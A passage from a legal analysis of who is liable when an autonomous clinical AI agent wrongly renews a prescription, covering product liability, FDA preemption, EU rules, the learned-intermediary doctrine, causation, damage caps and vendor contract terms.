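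The vendor could also be liable for failing to change the agent. Many states recognise a duty to warn about dangers that a maker discovers after sale. Courts have less often required makers to repair or recall a product without a regulator's order, because finding and fixing old machines is expensive. The vendor of a hosted agent does not have this problem, since it knows every customer and can add the hard stop overnight.

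If the vendor adds the stop after the patient's injury, federal courts will not let her use that change to prove a defect. She may use it to show that the stop was feasible if the vendor denies that it was. The rule does not cover changes made before the injury, so an update the vendor had already given other hospitals would be valuable evidence.

Changes by the hospital can give the vendor a different defence, because a maker is generally not liable for a defect that a buyer creates by substantially altering the product in a way the maker could not have foreseen. Replacing the vendor's instructions with the hospital's own might count as such an alteration, but choosing a setting that the vendor provided does not.

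### The base-model company and the firm that builds the agent

Many clinical agents run on a general model from another company, and the agent's developer adds instructions, connections to records and limits on what the agent may do. Under the Institute's restatement, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

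Conway applied both rules to Google in *Garcia*. Google had not sold the app, but Garcia alleged that it had contributed AI technology and supplied the computing power the app depended on. Conway held that these allegations were enough for the claim to proceed. She also indicated that Character Technologies' use of similar technology that Google had made public would not have been enough. The case settled before Garcia had to prove Google's role.

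Applied to a renewal agent, the rules would probably divide responsibility like this:

| Fault | Base-model company | Firm that built the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had no hard stop | Probably not liable, because the model was not the problem | Liable if a stop was a reasonable alternative |
| The model invented a recent potassium result | Possibly liable for a defective component | Probably liable for letting the model's text stand in for a laboratory record |
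| The model ignored an instruction to require a recent result | Possibly liable for a defective component | Probably liable for using an instruction where a fixed rule would have worked |
| Engineers from both companies designed a renewal process without a hard stop | Possibly liable for taking part in the integration | Liable if a stop was a reasonable alternative |

In each row, the patient has a stronger claim against the firm that built the agent than against the company that made the base model. A general model can be reasonable for many purposes and still be unsafe for prescribing without supervision, and the firm that chose that use could test the model for it. The base-model company will also point out that all language models sometimes invent facts, so the patient would have to show that a safer model was feasible. Her claim against that company is stronger if it advertised the model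 for unsupervised prescribing, or if it knew of this failure and didn't disclose it.

A hospital that builds its own agent on a general model complicates this division. Courts usually regard hospitals as providers of services, and in *Parker*, the New Mexico case about jaw implants, the court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a product it had used in treatment. The patient might then have no strict liability claim against the hospital, even though it designed the agent, but she would still have her negligence claims against it.

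### Preemption and the FDA

If the agent is a medical device, the vendor may argue that federal law blocks the claim. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, states may not impose requirements for a device's safety or effectiveness that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury's verdict can count as a state requirement, because the jury has found the maker's design unacceptable. Whether federal law blocks the claim depends mostly on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the device.

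In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, allegedly because of a defective wire. Medtronic had marketed the device through 510(k), a process in which the FDA decides whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed, reasoning that 510(k) review concerned equivalence more than safety and that the FDA had not required any particular design. The agency spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on premarket approval, its most demanding process.

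In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that federal law preempted the claims over design and labelling. The FDA had reviewed that specific device for safety and effectiveness, and Medtronic could not make changes affecting safety without permission. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements and state law imposes a matching duty.

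Few AI devices have gone through premarket approval. Most came through 510(k), and some through De Novo, a route for new types of device with low or moderate risk. IDx-DR, the retinal screening software, went through De Novo in 2018. The FDA considers safety and effectiveness in a De Novo review, so a maker has a better preemption argument than under 510(k). But the agency normally sets general conditions, called special controls, for the whole type of device instead of approving every detail of the design.

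A special control can preempt a claim that contradicts it. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a claim of inadequate tampon warnings was preempted because the FDA had specified what the warnings must cover. A control that only required a maker to test its software would be unlikely to preempt a claim that the software lacked a hard stop.

| Route to market | What the FDA decides | Usual effect on a state design claim |
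|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Whether this device is safe and effective | Preempted, unless the maker broke a federal requirement |
| De Novo | Whether general and special controls are enough for a new type of device | Proceeds, unless it conflicts with a specific control |
| 510(k) | Whether the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one | Proceeds |
| No review | Nothing | Proceeds |

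#### Where a renewal agent fits

The FDA may never have reviewed the agent. A 2016 statute excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device if it gives recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the reasons for them. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exclusion, saying it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

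That change helps developers of software that makes recommendations. An agent that sends a prescription renewal before anyone sees it does not fit the exclusion, because no professional reviews its reasons first. Deciding whether a months-old potassium result is good enough is a clinical decision, so the agent is probably legally a device, although the vendor might argue that renewals are administrative work, which the statute also excludes. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's pilot, so an agent can renew prescriptions there without a federal review of its design.

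This helps the patient, because without a federal requirement for the agent's design, the vendor has no *Riegel* defence, and an FDA decision not to enforce its rules does not create one. Lanphear notes that she cannot sue the vendor simply for failing to seek FDA review, because *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) and the federal device statute leave enforcement of those rules to the government. She can still argue that the design was unsafe. Lanphear expects that a story about a developer avoiding regulators could also impress a jury, whatever its legal merit.

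The position could change. The FDA has been consulting on generative AI in medicine, and the American Medical Association has called for oversight based on risk. If the FDA required premarket approval for agents that act alone, patients would get a stricter check before an agent reached them, but they would lose most design claims. A duty to monitor an agent's performance, which device makers want the FDA to keep light, would probably leave those claims intact.

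Updates complicate premarket approval too. The FDA can authorise a plan for future changes, so that a vendor does not need a new review for each one. If a vendor changed its model outside the authorised plan and the change injured a patient, the patient could argue that the vendor had broken a federal requirement, which is the kind of claim *Riegel* allows.

### The European Union's product liability directive

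The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 counts software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. An agent sold earlier remains under a 1985 directive that does not mention software.

Under the new rules, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries to people, even if another firm built it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that this liability does not cover money an agent loses for a customer, which matters for banking agents but not for the potassium patient. The maker of a defective component is also liable, so a European patient could sue the base-model company if the model itself was defective. A hospital that develops an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so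 the European rules avoid the gap that *Parker* may leave in the United States.

The patient does not have to propose an alternative design. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the hard stop would be good evidence of what was possible. She must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but under the directive a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence once she shows that her claim is plausible. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective.

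Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The vendor can rebut these presumptions. They would help patients most when nobody can explain a model's decision. In the potassium case the fault is easy to describe, so the order to disclose the agent's logs would probably help the patient more.

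The directive also directly addresses products that change. A maker that still controls its software is liable for a defect that an update introduces, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. It cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract. It also cannot reduce what it owes her by showing that someone else helped cause the harm, such as a physician who left the renewals unread. It may seek a contribution from that person afterwards.

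The vendor can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. An unforeseeable failure of a new model might qualify for it, but a missing laboratory result would not.

#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The product directive does little for a patient who complains that the hospital used a sound agent badly. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so fault-based claims depend on each country's ordinary law.

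The European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act, the EU's main law regulating AI, already provides a full rulebook. Kokalari's answer is incomplete for an injured patient, because the AI Act regulates companies and does not compensate the people they harm. A breach of the Act's safety rules could help a patient under the product directive, which presumes a defect when a product fails mandatory safety requirements. However, lawmakers have delayed a core part of the Act's safety rules.

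## Whether warning the clinician still protects the developer

The potassium patient could also claim that the vendor knew its agent did not see results from outside laboratories and failed to warn of the danger. If the vendor had described this gap in a manual for the hospital's physicians, it would argue under the learned-intermediary doctrine that warning them was enough. The doctrine is an exception to the usual rule that manufacturers must warn the people who will use their products, as the maker of a lawnmower must.

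### Where the rule came from

In 1948 a New York court dismissed a suit against a drug maker after a doctor prescribed a baby four times the proper dose. The court reasoned that the company had described its drug to doctors and told the family nothing. The learned intermediary doctrine got its name later, in the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), which courts usually cite as a 1966 decision.

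Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a chloroquine drug prescribed for arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her sight. In 1960 the maker, Sterling, began listing retinal damage on a product card that its salespeople gave to doctors, but according to testimony, doctors did not regularly consult these cards. Sterling did not write to all doctors about the danger until January 1963, a month after Cornish stopped taking the drug.

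The federal appeals court upheld an $80,000 judgment against the drug maker. Drug makers now rely on a phrase from that opinion, which called the doctor "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer." The court reasoned that a properly warned doctor has an excellent chance of preventing the injury, particularly one that develops slowly.

Later courts gave fuller reasons. In *Larkin v. Pfizer* (2004), Justice Cooper of Kentucky's highest court quotes the best-known explanation, from the federal case *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). It is that the doctor understands the drug's risks, knows the patient, and weighs both when deciding what to prescribe. Cooper adds that drug makers cannot easily reach every patient, and that a long list of rare side effects might frighten patients away from drugs they need.

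By 2004 courts in 34 states had adopted the rule, though Kentucky's justices split four to three. In 2007 West Virginia's highest court declined to adopt it, and Starcher (2007), a justice who agreed, called it "a giant toothless tiger". The state's legislature later enacted a version. *Beyond Automation* treats the rule as only a useful analogy outside the United States.

### How a maker uses the defence

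A maker begins by showing that it adequately warned the clinician. If it did, the claim fails even if no one warned the patient. In *Larkin*, a man developed a severe skin reaction, which his doctor blamed on an antibiotic, an anti-inflammatory drug or both. The makers' literature listed the reaction, and the doctor knew about the risk but had not told him. The court held that the doctrine applied. Cooper also quotes a Florida ruling that it does not matter whether the doctor reads the warning or passes it on.

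The warning must still be good enough to reach a busy doctor. A software vendor that mentioned the missing laboratory results only in its release notes could face the same problem Sterling did with its product card. A statement that the agent "may make mistakes" would be even weaker, because it gives a doctor nothing to check.

Even if the warning was inadequate, the maker can argue that a better one would not have changed the clinician's decision. According to Pharmaceutical Online (2024), the patient typically needs the prescribing doctor to testify that a better warning would have changed it, and most courts consider it irrelevant that the patient would have refused the treatment had they known of the risk.

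California relaxed this requirement in June 2024. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Justice Groban considered a claim against the maker of a device for electroconvulsive therapy. Cooley (2024) describes evidence that the patient's doctor would have passed on a stronger warning but still recommended the treatment. Boranian quotes the court's answer that a patient can prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have declined the treatment.

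Both versions of the test would protect the developer more when the clinician did less. If nobody read an agent's renewals, the developer could argue that no warning could have changed the physician's decision, because the physician never opened the list. California's version would not help the patient either, because a physician who never handled her request would not have passed the warning on. A court should instead ask what the hospital or the patient would have done with a proper warning, but it can do that only if it first accepts that the physician was not an intermediary.

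### When a maker must warn the patient

The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability requires a warning to the patient when the maker "knows or has reason to know" that clinicians will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

The most common exception to the doctrine is for mass immunisation clinics. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a polio vaccine's maker had to warn patients directly, because clinics gave the vaccine to everyone who came and no doctor weighed the risks for each person. In *Reyes*, also a vaccine case, the court gave the classic reasons for the doctrine but found that they did not protect the maker.

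In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), Massachusetts' highest court required the manufacturer of a birth control pill to warn patients directly. The court reasoned that women largely chose the pill themselves and saw a doctor about it only once a year, so they had little chance to discuss its risks. Nearly every other court that has considered this exception to the rule that warning the doctor is enough has rejected it. The Massachusetts court's reasoning still fits routine prescription renewals, because the patient may take the drug for years after the only real conversation about it.

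**Advertising to patients.** Wyeth advertised Norplant, a contraceptive implant, on television and in magazines such as *Glamour*. The women who sued said the advertisements praised its convenience but mentioned none of its dangers, such as pain and scarring during removal. In *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (O'Hern, 1999), New Jersey's highest court ruled five to two that a company advertising a drug to patients must also warn them.

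O'Hern checked the doctrine's premises against the facts. The company had encouraged women to ask for its product by name, so it could not credibly object that a warning would intrude on their relationship with their doctors. An industry that spent $1.3 billion a year on consumer advertising also could not claim that it had no means of reaching patients. O'Hern concluded that when all the premises are absent, the doctrine "simply drops out of the calculus" and the ordinary duty to warn returns. The warning is still presumed adequate if the company complied with the Food and Drug Administration's rules.

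As of 2004 only New Jersey recognised the advertising exception, so it is weak authority elsewhere. O'Hern's method is more useful than the exception because a court can apply it to an AI agent even where there has been no advertising.

### *Taylor* and the hospital that buys the device

In 2008 Dr Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's prostate with the da Vinci surgical robot. Bildsten had done two supervised operations with the robot, and this was his first without supervision. The maker, Intuitive Surgical, had advised surgeons to begin with simple cases and to avoid patients who were obese or had previously had lower abdominal surgery. Taylor weighed 280 pounds and had had three lower abdominal surgeries. His rectal wall was torn during the operation. He survived with serious disabilities and died about four years later.

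In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), Washington's highest court held that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, separate from its duty to warn the surgeon, Bildsten. Taylor's side had settled with the doctors and the hospital, and a jury had found that Intuitive was not negligent in warning Bildsten. Under the usual doctrine, that finding would have ended the warning claim, but the court ordered a new trial because of the duty to the hospital.

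Owens relied on a state statute that requires warnings "with the product", and the hospital had bought the robot. The hospital also decided which surgeons could use it, and could not set sensible requirements without knowing the risks. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do. The surgeon could not be the intermediary because surgeons have no duty to pass a maker's warnings on to the hospital.

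Lawyers who write for manufacturers dislike the decision. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, calls it an unwarranted expansion, and the law firm Morrison Foerster expects other states not to follow it. The statute limits the decision's reach, but *Lowe*, applying Virginia law, also required Cerner to warn both the surgeon and the hospital. The practical reason for warning the hospital is stronger for an agent than for a robot, because a surgeon can decline to operate on an unsuitable patient, but only the hospital can change what its agent may do.

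### The reasons at each level of authority

The classic reasons weaken at different points as an agent gains authority:

| Level of authority | Clinician knows the risks? | Clinician knows the patient? | Clinician makes the choice? | Does the doctrine fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Yes, if the warning is specific | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts, with sign-off one at a time | Yes, if the warning is specific | Usually | Yes | Mostly |
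| Drafts, with sign-off in batches | Perhaps | Barely | In name | Weakly |
| Acts and is reviewed afterwards | Perhaps | Only if the reviewer opens the record | No, but may reverse it | Only for harm the reviewer can still prevent |
| Acts alone | No clinician is involved | No clinician is involved | No | No |

When an AI agent recommends a treatment, the doctor can act on a specific warning before prescribing, so the learned intermediary doctrine works as it does for a drug. It works less well when the software invents convincing evidence. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that clinicians are less able than the developer to detect that kind of failure under normal working conditions. A warning about a specific gap should therefore protect the developer more than a general warning about invented facts.

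A doctor who approves renewals one at a time can still use the warning, which should preferably appear on the approval screen. When doctors approve sixty at once, they may know about the gap the warning describes but, like the staff of a mass vaccination clinic, they do not weigh it for each patient.

The vendor would cite the Florida ruling that a maker keeps its protection even if a doctor ignores the warning. That defense is good if the doctor had time to check and did not, but poor if the vendor built a button that approves the whole list and its own logs show approvals taking two seconds each, because the vendor then has reason to know that doctors are not in a position to reduce the risk.

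When a physician reviews the agent's actions only afterwards, the vendor still has an argument for protection if the injury develops slowly. The court in *Sterling* thought a warning especially useful for such injuries, and a warned physician who read the list promptly would have had days to call the potassium patient. The physician could not have prevented an allergic reaction to the first tablet, so the vendor should lose the protection for fast injuries.

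The reviewer may also never have met the patient. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) describes the individual provider as someone who "presumably knows the patient", but a hospital can assign its renewal list to any available physician.

**Acts alone.** None of the classic reasons for warning the clinician instead of the patient remains, and the practical ones are weak too. The agent already exchanges messages with the patient, so the vendor could easily tell her that software is handling the renewal, that it cannot see tests from other laboratories, and that she should report any recent potassium test before taking more tablets. She does not need medical training to understand this warning.

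A vendor might still argue that the physician whose name is on the prescription is responsible. Tschider (2025) warns in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* that courts that rely on physicians' expertise will deny compensation to more injured patients. To avoid that, a court should ask what the named physician could have done with the warning before the harm, whatever the contract says about who was practicing medicine.

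### Whether the hospital can be the intermediary

The vendor's best alternative is to argue that it warned the hospital. The restatement's rule covers warnings to prescribers and "other health-care providers" who can reduce the risk, arguably including hospitals. Most courts have also held that vaccine makers met their duty when they gave full information to an institutional buyer, such as the Centers for Disease Control, and reasonably relied on it to warn the public. Indiana has a similar defence outside medicine. FBT Gibbons' *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* describes a case in which a jury found for a manufacturer after the judge told jurors to consider whether a fire department knew or should have known of the danger to its firefighter.

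Tennessee is less receptive to the learned-intermediary defence. In *Evelyn Nye v. Bayer Cropscience, Inc*, Justice Lee held that the trial judge had wrongly told jurors to treat an employer, instead of its worker, as the consumer to warn. Lee also noted that Tennessee courts limit the doctrine to medical products. A vendor that describes its agent as administrative software to avoid federal device rules would therefore have trouble claiming the defence.

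A warning to the hospital should count when the hospital can remove the danger for every patient before the agent starts work, as it could with the missing laboratory results. If the vendor had clearly told the hospital about them in writing, the vendor would have a reasonable defence to the warning claim, though not to a claim that the agent needed a hard stop, and the patient's case against the hospital would be much stronger. A warning to the hospital should not be enough when someone has to judge the individual patient, such as whether her kidneys can tolerate the drug, because a purchasing committee never makes that judgment.

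### Whether the agent can be the intermediary

Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) asks whether AI that replaces a physician should count as a learned intermediary. The law firm's question concerns drug makers. For example, the maker of spironolactone warns prescribers about potassium. If an AI agent does the prescribing, the company might say that the agent has received the warning.

An agent can store all drug labels and may recall them better than a doctor, but it knows the patient only through the records it can reach. The more basic obstacle to treating it as a learned intermediary is that the doctrine moves the duty to warn the patient from the drug maker to someone who owes her care and whom she can sue for malpractice. An agent owes no legal duty, so the patient would lose the maker's warning and get nothing in return. The maker would do better to argue that the hospital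 took over the prescriber's role when it deployed the agent.

The agent's developer has an even weaker argument, since it would be claiming to have met its duty by warning its own product. But Winston & Strawn sensibly suggests that companies that expect AI to use their safety information may have to publish it in a form AI systems can process reliably.

### AI that advises patients directly

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish AI that works behind a clinician from AI that advises patients. When the AI works behind a clinician, warning the clinician may still protect the developer, although they note doubts about whether a doctor can act as an intermediary for a system whose reasoning is opaque. When a chatbot advises a patient directly, no clinician stands between them, so the basis for that protection disappears. Courts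 have not settled which theory of liability applies instead. Etkin and Joralemon mention Utah's renewal pilot as a third path but don't analyze it. Like the chatbot, an agent that acts alone has no clinician between it and the patient, but the hospital or company behind it has taken on the patient's care.

Their more immediate concern is what doctors should ask. In one example, ChatGPT found no interaction between Paxlovid, a Covid treatment, and verapamil, a blood pressure drug, although the combination can make blood pressure fall dangerously. That test dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how accurate current models are. But patients do act on such advice. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults, 21.5 percent had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users, about 7 percent of everyone surveyed, had changed their medicines because of it.

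Etkin and Joralemon argue that clinicians who fail to ask patients about AI advice could eventually breach the standard of care. The duty to ask would come from ordinary malpractice law, not from the learned-intermediary doctrine, which governs makers' duties. Accreditation rules already require clinicians to ask what patients are taking, including supplements, but those questions can miss a drug that a patient has stopped, or is thinking of starting, on a chatbot's advice. Etkin and Joralemon recommend a short intake question about AI advice and a note of how the clinician dealt with the answer.

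No court appears to have required doctors to ask patients about AI use, and a patient would need an expert to testify that competent doctors ask. Many probably do not. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 29 percent of physicians had never had a patient disclose AI use. A common practice of not asking would help the doctor in a state that judges care by custom, but where courts apply a reasonable care standard, it would help the patient that asking takes so little effort.

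A renewal agent could ask the same question. Suppose the potassium patient had asked a chatbot how to eat less salt, and it had suggested a salt substitute. Many salt substitutes contain potassium chloride, which is dangerous with spironolactone. She might not think to mention a seasoning when the agent asked about her medicines.

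## Proving causation and dividing the damages

If the potassium patient had been using a salt substitute, every defendant would argue that it, rather than the tablets, stopped her heart. To prove causation, she must show that she would probably have avoided the injury but for the defendant's breach, but she doesn't have to show that the tablets were the only cause.

### What would have happened otherwise

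Her lawyer first tries to show that high potassium caused the cardiac arrest. A heart tracing from just before the arrest would be good evidence of this. A blood sample taken after she was revived is weaker evidence, because potassium can also rise during a cardiac arrest.

If the pharmacy's records show that she still had two weeks of tablets from her previous supply, she may never have taken any from the renewal. She could then argue that refusing the renewal would have led someone to call her or order a blood test, but she would have to prove that this would have happened within nine days.

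She must imagine a different course of events for each breach she alleges:

| Alleged breach | What she says would have happened | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor left out a hard stop | A clinician would have held the renewal and ordered a test in time | The clinician would have approved it anyway |
| The hospital did not connect outside laboratories | The agent would have received the abnormal result and refused | The agent might have renewed the drug regardless |
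| The physician left the list unread | The physician would have noticed the old test and called her | The hospital's record showed a normal result |

The vendor could weaken her claim by showing that physicians at this hospital approved nearly every held request within seconds, since a hard stop might then have changed nothing. In *Bolitho*, the House of Lords said that a defendant cannot escape liability by claiming that he would have committed another breach anyway. That rule stops physicians from using their own carelessness as a defense, but it does not clearly stop the vendor from using the physicians' carelessness. A court should assume a competent review in both cases, because otherwise two careless parties could defeat the claim by blaming each other.

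#### Loss of a chance

Sometimes a patient can prove only that a breach worsened her odds. Suppose the potassium patient would have had a 45 percent chance of avoiding the arrest if someone had stopped the drug on the day of the renewal, but had a 20 percent chance once the renewal went out. Under the ordinary rule she recovers nothing, because the arrest would probably have happened anyway.

Many states let a patient treat the lost chance as the injury. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), Massachusetts' highest court told juries to multiply the full damages by the drop in the patient's chances. If the full damages were $1.5 million, a drop of 25 percentage points would lead to an award of $375,000.

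The Texas Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Kramer v. Lewisville Memorial Hospital* (1993). So did the House of Lords in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a doctor's delay had cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 percent. The Massachusetts court limited its ruling to malpractice, so a patient there might recover for a lost chance from the hospital and the physician but get nothing from the vendor.

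### Replaying the case

An expert can rerun the request with different information to find out what the agent would have done. The test requires the same model version, instructions and settings, and the patient's record as it stood on the day of the original request. The expert also needs to run it many times because the agent's answers can vary.

An expert might run the agent on the original record 200 times and get 190 renewals, then repeat the test with the outside laboratory's result added and get only eight. That would be strong evidence that the missing result led to the renewal. If the agent still renewed the drug 170 times with the result added, connecting the laboratory would probably not have protected the patient, and she would do better to challenge the vendor's rules.

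The expert can do all this without explaining how the model works, just as a clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. The model's opacity is a bigger problem when the patient has to identify a defect, because, as Stanford HAI reports, showing that the software made an error is not enough.

Updates are a bigger obstacle to a replay, because the company behind the base model may have withdrawn the old version by the time of the lawsuit. The hospital may not be able to help, because developers often hold the logs and performance data that would explain a failure, as Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance* points out.

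*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that hospitals secure contractual rights to version histories and audit logs, and the right to return to an earlier version where feasible. That last right is meant for safety, but it also gives the vendor a reason to keep old versions working. The patient has no such contract and must ask a court to order disclosure.

A federal judge may tell jurors to assume that records the vendor deleted were unfavourable to it, but only if the vendor meant to deprive another party of them. Routine deletion normally leads to milder remedies.

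### Inferring fault from the accident

A patient who cannot show exactly what went wrong may be able to rely on res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the accident. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a shop's upper window onto a passer-by, who did not have to prove how it fell. The doctrine applies only if the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without negligence and the evidence points to the defendant, traditionally because the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm.

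The potassium patient would struggle to meet either condition. People with heart failure can have cardiac arrests even when nobody has been careless, and the hospital, the vendor and the laboratory each controlled part of the process. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) helps somewhat with control. Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and California's highest court let him use the doctrine against the doctors and nurses who had looked after him while he was unconscious. The potassium patient also could not see what happened, but many courts have confined *Ybarra* to facts close to its own.

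The doctrine fits better when an agent sends one patient's drug to another. Even then, the vendor could argue that a carefully built model occasionally makes such mistakes, so the mistake does not imply negligence. That defence is risky because, if the vendor knew such mistakes were unavoidable, the jury will want to know why it sold the agent to work without sign-off.

In product liability, the malfunction doctrine lets a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way that normally results from one and the evidence rules out other likely causes. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), a family blamed a fatal house fire on a refrigerator's wiring, while the defendants blamed grease on the stove. New York's highest court sent the case to trial because a jury could rule out the stove based on the family's expert evidence.

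The doctrine would apply to an agent that failed to apply its own limit on the age of test results, but not to one that had no such limit, because that agent worked as designed. The patient would also have to rule out the hospital's settings and connections as the cause. The doctrine is most useful when the logs are gone, and in the potassium case the missing hard stop is better evidence.

### Sharing liability between defendants

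If the jury finds several defendants liable, the amount the patient can collect from each depends on state law. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole sum from any of them, and the one who pays can seek contribution from the others. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages, so she bears the loss if one of them is bankrupt.

Many states hold a defendant liable for the whole loss in some circumstances and only for its own share in others. California keeps joint liability for economic loss, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each defendant owes only its own share of non-economic loss, such as pain. In Texas, a defendant normally owes the whole sum only if the jury assigns it more than half of the responsibility. English law generally makes each defendant who caused the same injury liable for all of it.

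Juries in many states can also assign fault to someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. If the patient did not sue the laboratory and the jury found the lab 10 percent at fault, she could lose a tenth of her damages.

#### Damage caps

Many states cap non-economic damages in malpractice cases. California's cap for injuries other than death is $470,000 in 2026 and rises every year. Courts in Illinois and Georgia have struck down malpractice caps. Malpractice caps usually protect only health care providers, not software developers, but some states cap non-economic damages in injury cases generally, which can help developers too.

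A developer that treats patients through its own physicians, as Doctronic does under its terms, might qualify as a provider. A vendor that only sells software to hospitals would find it harder to qualify. If the vendor had already defeated a malpractice claim by arguing, as HeartWise did, that it was not a provider, it could hardly claim a provider's cap on damages.

### The potassium case in figures

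Suppose the jury puts the patient's economic loss at $600,000 and her non-economic loss at $900,000, a total of $1.5 million. It finds the clinician 20 percent at fault, the hospital 50 percent and the developer 30 percent. The state uses several liability.

Without a cap, each defendant pays its percentage of $1.5 million. If a $500,000 cap on non-economic loss protects only providers, and the court applies it before dividing the damages, the clinician and the hospital pay their percentages of $1.1 million, which is the $600,000 economic loss plus the capped $500,000. The developer still pays 30 percent of $1.5 million.

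The last column adds an indemnity clause in which the hospital has agreed to pay the developer's losses from patients' claims:

| | No cap | Cap for providers | Cap, and hospital indemnifies developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician pays | $300,000 | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Hospital pays | $750,000 | $550,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer pays | $450,000 | $450,000 | $0 |
| Patient receives | $1,500,000 | $1,220,000 | $1,220,000 |

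The cap costs the patient $280,000. The developer has less than a third of the fault but pays more than a third of what the patient receives. If the hospital employs the clinician, it will usually pay the clinician's share as well.

The indemnity clause makes no difference to the patient as long as the hospital can pay, but it nearly doubles the hospital's bill. The hospital's $1 million includes $520,000 for non-economic loss, $250,000 for its own share and $270,000 for the developer's. That total exceeds the cap, but the cap probably does not protect the hospital, because it owes the extra money under a contract and not as malpractice damages. Courts generally want clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence, so the hospital would look for ambiguity in the clause.

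States differ in how they divide and cap damages, and the order of the steps can change the result. If a court divided the damages first and then applied a separate $500,000 cap to each provider, the cap would have no effect, because the clinician's $180,000 share of the non-economic loss and the hospital's $450,000 share are both below it. If the two providers shared one cap, their combined $630,000 would fall to $500,000, and the patient would receive $1.37 million.

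Under joint and several liability with no cap, the patient could collect all $1.5 million from the hospital, which would then have to recover $450,000 from the developer and $300,000 from the clinician. If the developer had gone out of business, the hospital and the clinician would bear its share instead of the patient.

### What vendor contracts do

The contract between the developer and the hospital often determines who ultimately pays. Besides an indemnity clause, it may contain a disclaimer, which denies responsibility for certain results, and a liability limit, which caps what the developer owes the hospital. According to Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care*, AI vendors typically present their products as only tools and try to disclaim liability for how providers use them, while providers increasingly expect vendors to take responsibility for their products.

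The contract does not bind the patient, who never signed it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that contracts cannot remove duties imposed by law. Broad disclaimers, which Medical Economics (2026) describes as standard, do not relieve the physician of responsibility either.

#### The terms of the model companies

A vendor's contract can cap its liability at a low amount. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's terms for business customers limit the company's liability to the fees paid over the previous twelve months. A hospital that had paid $200,000 in that period could recover at most that amount towards its $550,000 share. The limit does not apply to Anthropic's indemnities, so customers need to know what those cover.

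Indemnities from model companies often concern copyright and similar claims. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, describes an indemnity for customers who build on its models, including for claims that an output infringes intellectual property. An injured patient's claim is different, so a firm that builds a clinical agent should not assume the indemnity covers it.

*Shadow AI in Consumer Health* (Chua, McMahon and Kos, 2026) compares the terms that five AI companies set for general-purpose assistants. The terms include limits on liability and rules for firms that build on the models. Google bars these firms from letting people use its generative AI services for clinical purposes. Anthropic requires a qualified professional to review the output in health care uses.

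A firm that built the potassium agent under either set of terms would probably have broken them, because nobody reviewed the renewal before it went out. The model company could then refuse to reimburse the firm. The patient could use the same terms as evidence that the firm's supplier had warned it not to let the agent act alone. Large customers can negotiate different terms, so the patient's lawyer would need the actual agreement.

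#### What hospitals ask for

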